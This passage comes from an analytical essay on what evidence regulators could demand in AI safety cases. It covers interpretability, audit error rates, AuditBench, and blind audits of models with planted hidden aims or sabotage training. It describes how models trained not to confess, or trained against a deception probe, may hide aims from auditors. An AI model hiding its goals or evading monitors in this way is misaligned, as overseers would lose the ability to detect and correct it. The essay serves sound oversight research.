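Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made an earlier case for such access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They complain that current outside tests mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe, instead of checking by "more objective means", and compare this to doing biology without a microscope. They are right that outsiders who can see only outputs will miss things. But bacteriologists using electron microscopes mistook mesosomes, which were artifacts of sample preparation, for real cell structures, and a developer's sparse autoencoder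 could mislead outside teams in a similar way.

### What reviewers of safety cases have learned

A separate team within Anthropic checked the facts in the company's 2025 pilot report and repeated parts of the analysis, and METR wrote an independent assessment. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of the public version, but METR saw a fuller text and could request information from many parts of the company. Bowman recalls that it took several attempts to work out which files to share and what METR should ask for. Both groups disagreed with some details but accepted that the risk was very low.

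METR's agreement carries independent weight because it had no financial relationship with Anthropic and published its disagreements. But METR was assessing an argument, and it relied largely on evidence that Anthropic had collected. Its agreement also came late, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and the report at the end of October. The team worked on the report for about six months and talked to hundreds of people. They spent most of that time on practical matters, such as who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. One neglected problem with file permissions turned out to affect two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe. The team also learned that an interpretability method they had not been prioritising could strengthen part of the argument.

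In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published part of a possible safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They argued that a model can't scheme well enough to do serious harm if it fails tests of stealth and of understanding its own situation. This argument depends on the model trying its best in the tests, but it doesn't require a mechanistic explanation.

The safety researcher Stephen Barrett led a review of this case in 2026, then worked with others to try to apply it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company deciding whether an AI agent should write code for robots that work beside people. The company would need to know more than whether the underlying model was likely to scheme. If it planned to shut the agent down at the first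 sign of trouble, for example, it would have to consider how long detection and response would take, how much more capable the agent might become by then, and what to do about code already running in robots it had sold.

Barrett's group warns that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system well enough, because companies write these documents under time pressure and AI can now produce a coherent argument that no person has thought through. The group wants the decision-maker to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it, make predictions from it and revise it. This requirement depends on trained judgment. The group would also use a form of convergence, comparing the argument with sources outside the project and having its writers explain any conflict.

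Reviewers may also need to check how evidence was produced, not just what the developer calls it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence in safety cases into seven families. It lists "mechanistic" and "expert-driven" evidence separately, though it allows the families to overlap. These two nearly always overlap in interpretability, because an expert or a language model had to decide what the features mean. A manager who can explain a safety case fluently may never have asked who labeled the features. Barrett's group has written questions to test a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone.

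## Which kind of objectivity a safety case should demand

A regulator that asks only for "objective" interpretability evidence will get whichever kind is easiest to supply. One developer will publish its code, another will report that two teams agreed, and another will describe its staff's long experience. So the regulator has to say in advance what it will accept. It could require the one true mechanism, a fixed procedure, agreement between observers, the judgment of qualified experts, or the convergence of independent methods. It could also accept any method with a measured error rate.

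### The case for each standard

The argument for demanding the true mechanism is short:

1. In a safety case, a developer predicts what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.
2. What the model does there depends on the mechanism that actually produces its behaviour, not on a convenient description of it.
3. So the developer should have to identify that mechanism.

Nobody can check whether a developer has complied with this standard, because several incompatible explanations may fit everything a regulator can measure. The developer will naturally submit the one it prefers. Defenders of the standard can reply that developers should claim only what all the explanations that fit have in common. That is good advice, but a regulator who follows it is checking whether the experiments could have ruled out the alternatives, rather than checking directly for truth.

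A fixed procedure is much easier to check. Setting the method by rule beforehand also stops developers from picking a flattering one after they see the results. But whoever writes the rule may also be choosing the answer, as Mahale's conflicting results for GPT-2 Small showed. The best reply is that they at least choose in public, before anyone knows which company will benefit. A fixed procedure is therefore a good defence against slanted reports, but it does little to protect against a mistake in the rule.

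Agreement between teams matters because the developer has an interest in the outcome. A second competent team need not share that interest, so a conclusion both teams reach is less likely to be biased by it. Mahale goes further: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Teams that learned the field from the same papers may still share a mistake. Agreement is still useful as a minimum requirement, because if two teams can't agree on which of a model's features represent deception, a regulator has little reason to rely on either team's answer.

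People who would defer to experts argue that no written rule covers every network, and that researchers who have studied thousands of features notice things a rule would miss. But certified bite-mark examiners could have made the same argument about their own experience. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) suggests the reply that society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how they think because it examines them, monitors their results and can withdraw their licence. The comparison is fair, but it helps only where someone learns the outcome, and researchers who conclude that a model is not deceptive may never learn whether they were right.

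The argument for convergence is that methods with different weaknesses seldom make the same mistake, so a result they share is probably correct. But methods that look independent can still share a weakness. To check for this, researchers could run two methods on models with planted aims and count how often both fail together. The regulator should then rely on that count rather than on the variety of methods.

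That leaves measured error rates, for which the argument is:

1. A regulator needs to know how likely the developer's conclusion is to be wrong.
2. A published procedure, a second opinion, a credential or an additional method doesn't supply that number.
3. Tests on models whose hidden contents somebody else knows do supply it, at least roughly.
4. So a regulator should accept any method that does well on such tests, and be wary of any method that nobody has tested.

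Planted aims may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training, so the measured error rate may not carry over. Nobody can fully answer this objection yet. But it applies to every method, including those with no measured error rate, so it is a reason to test on a wider range of models, not to return to relying on credentials. Error rates are the best default, though they matter less for claims that another team can easily check directly.

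### Why agencies under challenge prefer rules

Regulators may choose a fixed procedure anyway, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that quantitative rigour comes from political and social pressure, not from anything inherent in science. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) describes impersonal rules as a response to distrust. Skill and unwritten knowledge work well in a tightly knit group, but strangers can't judge them, so people who must answer to strangers write rules.

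For example, from 1936 the US Army Corps of Engineers had to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. At first the Corps calculated loosely, and the congressmen who oversaw it seldom objected because they wanted projects in their own districts. Then power companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent representatives to the hearings. They made the Corps explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its use of discretion.

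A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, caused the Corps more trouble. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits would decide which of them got it. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. They fought openly for more than a decade, and afterwards it seemed that only uniform methods could prevent another such fight.

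An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position if two competent teams analysed a model with different defensible settings. Also, if it delayed a valuable model because its experts felt uneasy about some features, lawyers for the well-funded developer would ask which rule the model had broken.

But rules can keep some of what experts know from reaching the public. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgment. They largely lost, because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standardisation. As a result, Porter writes, investors receive accounts that can be perfectly legal and thoroughly misleading, with no expert opinion on whether the firm is sound. An interpretability auditor confined to a checklist might similarly notice an odd feature and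 have nowhere to report it. People also look for ways around rules, as tax accountants do with each new regulation.

Feakins and colleagues object to rigid standards because, in the safety-case tradition, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that a particular system meets it in a particular setting. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. A sensible compromise is to fix a minimum procedure and require auditors to add a signed opinion. Porter seems open to something like this, saying in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* that professional discretion can temper rules.

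### How American courts combine the standards

Courts regularly have to deal with experts whose methods judges can't assess for themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's reasoning and methods before letting a jury hear the conclusion. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) lists five factors that judges consider:

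- whether anyone can test the method and show it to be wrong
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- the existence of standards that control how experts use the method
- general acceptance among the relevant experts

These factors include most of the candidate standards in some form. Standards for how a technique is used are close to a fixed procedure, and peer review and general acceptance are forms of agreement among experts. Judges don't have to decide whether the conclusion is true. Convergence is not listed, but a judge may still consider it because the Court called the inquiry flexible and made no single factor decisive.

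That flexibility allows a judge who is persuaded by general acceptance to admit a method whose error rate nobody knows, as judges did for years with bite marks. According to Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the latest change to the rule on expert testimony began with a 2016 phone call from Eric Lander, co-chair of the presidential science council's study of forensic evidence. The accompanying note suggests that experts may not claim a "zero rate of error".

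Judges may soon have to apply similar scrutiny to AI-generated evidence. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposed Rule 707, which a US committee approved in June 2025. The rule would hold such evidence to a Daubert-like test when no human expert presents it, and courts would not presume the evidence reliable just because it came from a computer and appears objective. This seems right for interpretability too, where nobody should trust an automatic label more than a researcher's opinion merely because a program wrote it.

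A legal test is of limited use to people who can't see the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examined criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. Courts overwhelmingly refused to order disclosure of its source code, both under the older Frye test, which considers only general acceptance, and under Daubert, which includes testing and error rates and so might have been expected to make disclosure easier. They often accepted the developer's own validation studies as sufficient. A regulator who adopts the Daubert factors should therefore also secure access to the model. The regulator's decision is also harder than a judge's, because a judge decides only whether a jury may hear the evidence, while the regulator must decide whether the evidence is enough.

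### Matching the standard to the claim

How much evidence is enough depends on what the developer is claiming.

| Claim | What would support it | What a regulator should demand |
|---|---|---|
| This part affects that output | Patching on stated inputs, with a stated replacement and output measure | A fixed procedure that another team can rerun |
| This feature represents deception | New examples that separate deception from fiction, error and tact, plus interventions | Agreement on what counts as deception, then a measured error rate |
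| The model has no hidden aim | Blind audits of many other models, with and without planted aims | A known detection rate and false-alarm rate |

A claim about an effect belongs on the intervention rung of the causal ladder. It describes what happens when someone changes a part of the network, without specifying what the part is for. If a developer reports that switching off an attention head lowers the score for "Mary", a second team can check the result with only the model, the sentences and the settings. The finding can be reliable even if thousands of explanations of the whole network fit equally well.

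To say what a feature represents, researchers have to rule out other interpretations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts contain only male doctors and no other men. One neuron is active when the model chooses a masculine Spanish word for "the". It may be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Observers could agree about the training texts and still not know which interpretation is right. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two.

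Deception is harder because people also have to decide what the word covers. Whether a tactful omission counts depends partly on how people use the word, so their agreement is evidence about it. Researchers can then measure how well a feature or probe tracks the agreed category. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand were deceptive, a monitor with those rates would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

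The claim that a model has no hidden aim is negative, so a developer can't support it by pointing to anything in the model. The developer has to show that a search would have found an aim if there had been one. This was the main point of disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR also complained that Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to count against its conclusion.

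METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about an aim that a model would act on only when a rare opportunity arose.

### What a clean audit is worth

A strict test can miss most of the effects it is meant to detect. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a language model does suspiciously well on the published versions of benchmark questions. The researchers added a ten-point advantage to their data to see whether the audit would detect it. With 200 mathematics questions, a simple statistical rule caught it in 96% of simulated audits, but the stricter rule they had registered for announcing a result caught it in only 5%. The stricter rule gave a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time, so it would have looked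 rigorous to anyone who didn't check its detection rate.

The same reasoning applies to hidden aims. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden aim before the audit, d the share of such models that the audit flags, and f the share of innocent models that it flags. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden aim is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden aim (p) and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of the models without one (f). Of 1,000 models, 950 have no hidden aim, and 855 of those pass. If the audit detects 75% of hidden aims, an average of 12.5 of the other 50 also pass, so a model that passes has a 12.5 in 867.5 chance of having a hidden aim, or about 1.4%. If the audit detects only 29%, an average of 35.5 of the 50 pass and the chance is about 4%, only slightly below the original 5%.

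The 29% is the lowest detection rate reasonably compatible with Anthropic's blind audit, in which all three teams with full access found the planted aim. If each team succeeds with probability d and the teams are independent, all three succeed with probability d³. This falls to 2.5% when d is about 29%, so a two-sided 95% interval runs from 29% to 100%. The 63% failure rate mentioned earlier comes from a one-sided limit, which is slightly more generous. The best guess is higher than 29%, but a safety case shouldn't rely on the best guess from three trials.

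Even the 29% rests on too strong an assumption, because all three teams examined the same model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that success depends heavily on which behaviour researchers plant. With ordinary chat access, its AI investigator identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model. Testing only one of these behaviours would therefore have given an estimated detection rate of either 94% or 6%. Having more teams examine the same model would make the estimate more precise, but no more representative of hidden aims in general.

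In the worst case, three teams examining one model count as a single trial. The lower limit then drops to 2.5%, and a clean audit would raise the chance of a hidden aim to 5.4%, because the auditors would flag models without a hidden aim more often than models with one. It would be unreasonable to believe the teams were that bad, but their three successes don't rule it out.

*AuditBench* also gives some measured rates to put into the formula, again with a starting chance of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

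| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average across tools on the hardest *AuditBench* models | 4.4% |
| 29% | Lower limit from three successes in three trials | 4.0% |
| 58% | Best tool across all *AuditBench* models | 2.4% |
| 75% | Illustration | 1.4% |
| 90% | Illustration | 0.6% |

The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, which raised these rates. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

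Anthropic has since run a blind audit with a better design. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company and included two without that training. One human auditor, using about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts for the other two didn't stand out among thousands of others.

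Using several models, including innocent ones, is an improvement. But three successes are compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and two innocent models without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The 10% in the calculation is therefore an assumption. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide, so the result is about the easiest cases, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge.

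To bring the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to below 1%, an audit needs a detection rate of about 83%. A developer could establish that rate as a lower limit by finding the hidden aims in all 20 of 20 different models. Researchers can already build that many, since *AuditBench* has 56. Making the models varied enough and finding every hidden aim would be harder.

### Rival proposals

Lee and colleagues think that interpretability should count as a form of evaluation in its own right once its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They point out that two models with the same test scores may rely on very different mechanisms, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. They are right that researchers who could reliably tell these apart would learn something they couldn't learn from the scores. But they concede that many current features don't meet these criteria. Changing a feature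 often affects several behaviours or has inconsistent effects on similar inputs, and often several features influence the same behaviour. Their demand for predictions is also close to a demand for error rates, since testing predictions involves counting how often they fail.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* makes the opposite complaint, that people expect too much from looking inside a model. It argues that looking inside is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. In one clinical study it cites, a model's internal activity registered hazards 53 percentage points more often than its answers did, so a hospital that relied on the internal evidence would have overestimated the model. The paper proposes authorising a particular use only if it meets all six conditions: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring,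 a responsible party, a right of appeal and a way to revoke permission.

This is a good way to license a system that reads X-rays. It works less well for a model that may have hidden aims, because monitoring and revocation depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. A model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do serious harm would meet all six conditions up to that point. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that internal evidence can provide distinctive information about a model's objectives, so it leaves room for a stricter rule in such cases.

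Seth and Sankarapu want that stricter rule. They accept behavioural tests for claims about bias or the presence of an ability, but hold that developers need internal evidence to claim that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that a model that suppresses its aim during a test produces the same test results as a model without one. This is true if the suppression is perfect. But a model's internals may also contain an aim that no probe detects, so internal evidence needs a measured detection rate as much as behavioural evidence does. The three best tools in *AuditBench* only questioned the model from outside, which makes it doubtful that internal evidence is always necessary.

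They propose a trial in which an independent verifier repeats three kinds of analysis inside a secure computer. A probe would have to rank positive cases above negative ones at least 95% of the time, switching off certain components would have to change the behaviour by a set amount, and a comparison would have to show that the relevant pattern arose during safety training. A third party could set the minimum thresholds, and the verifier would publish the result even if the analysis failed. These are good rules, but the trial covers only claims that a model reliably does something, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It would not test the negative claims that most worry Seth and Sankarapu.

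When engineers are looking for problems, interpretability only has to be useful, because they can follow up a lead and discard it if it is wrong. In one set of *AuditBench* runs, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success at finding opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although two tools that worked from outside the model reached 15 in 16. But a tool that often supplies good leads may still miss most hidden aims, so its usefulness is no reason to be reassured when it finds no problems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly tested whether understanding a model makes it safer, or whether other methods would do just as well.

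In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require researchers to list every safety claim in a paper with the materials needed to check it. Researchers would publish those materials or, if that were dangerous, show them to confidential reviewers. If neither were possible, the claim could appear as background but couldn't support a decision to release a model. Regulators should copy this last rule, because a developer that withheld its evidence would have to weaken its claim. Reproducibility alone can't show that a method finds what it is meant to find, though, and system cards don't go through conference review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that researchers would develop through continuous collaborative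 review, which could suit a field whose methods change every few months.

### Who chooses the auditors, and what the model trained against

Any of these standards can fail if the developer controls the people who apply it. Porter gives three reasons why accountants avoid printing opinions about the firms they audit. Announcing that a client is close to bankruptcy is awkward, and investors may sue if a favourable opinion proves wrong. Perhaps most importantly, government regulators press accountants to use standard categories and report the figures without comment. An AI auditor who depends on developers for work faces the same awkwardness but, at present, much less risk of being sued.

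In the saboteur experiment, Anthropic researchers built the models, and another Anthropic researcher examined them with the company's own tool. This was a sensible way to test the company's internal process, since that researcher plays a similar role in its real audits. An outsider would still want someone else to choose the test models, because a developer can raise its detection rate by planting aims that are easy to find. METR was an outside reviewer, but it relied on Anthropic for an unredacted report and for answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of those answers, which the public can't check, led METR to soften its criticisms.

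A regulator could choose auditors itself and pay them from a fee on all developers, but it would have few to choose from. Seth and Sankarapu name only four organisations that regularly get early access to leading models, and note that such groups are largely American and British. These groups may share funders and habits of thought, so the regulator should also look for auditors in other countries.

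Even an independent auditor can be misled if the developer has trained the model against the auditor's instrument. If a developer penalises its model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become more honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe will find no deception in either case. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could also train a model to have a tidy internal pattern that satisfies the verifier but does little in actual use.

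*AuditBench* shows how much training a model not to confess when questioned can matter. Sheshadri and colleagues trained all their models this way, but used a stronger method on some than on others. Audits succeeded on average 51% of the time on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest. The hardest group had received the stronger training, but it had also learned its behaviour from examples instead of documents.

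A developer can have a similar effect without meaning to. If it audits several versions of a model, changes whatever looks bad and releases the first version that passes, it has selected for passing the audit. A safety case should therefore list the instruments the developer used during training or to choose between versions. The auditor should keep at least one instrument that the developer has never used, and should measure detection rates on test models trained in the same way as the real one. If that training cut the detection rate from 75% to 29%, the chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit would be 4%, not the 1.4% calculated from the developer's older figures.
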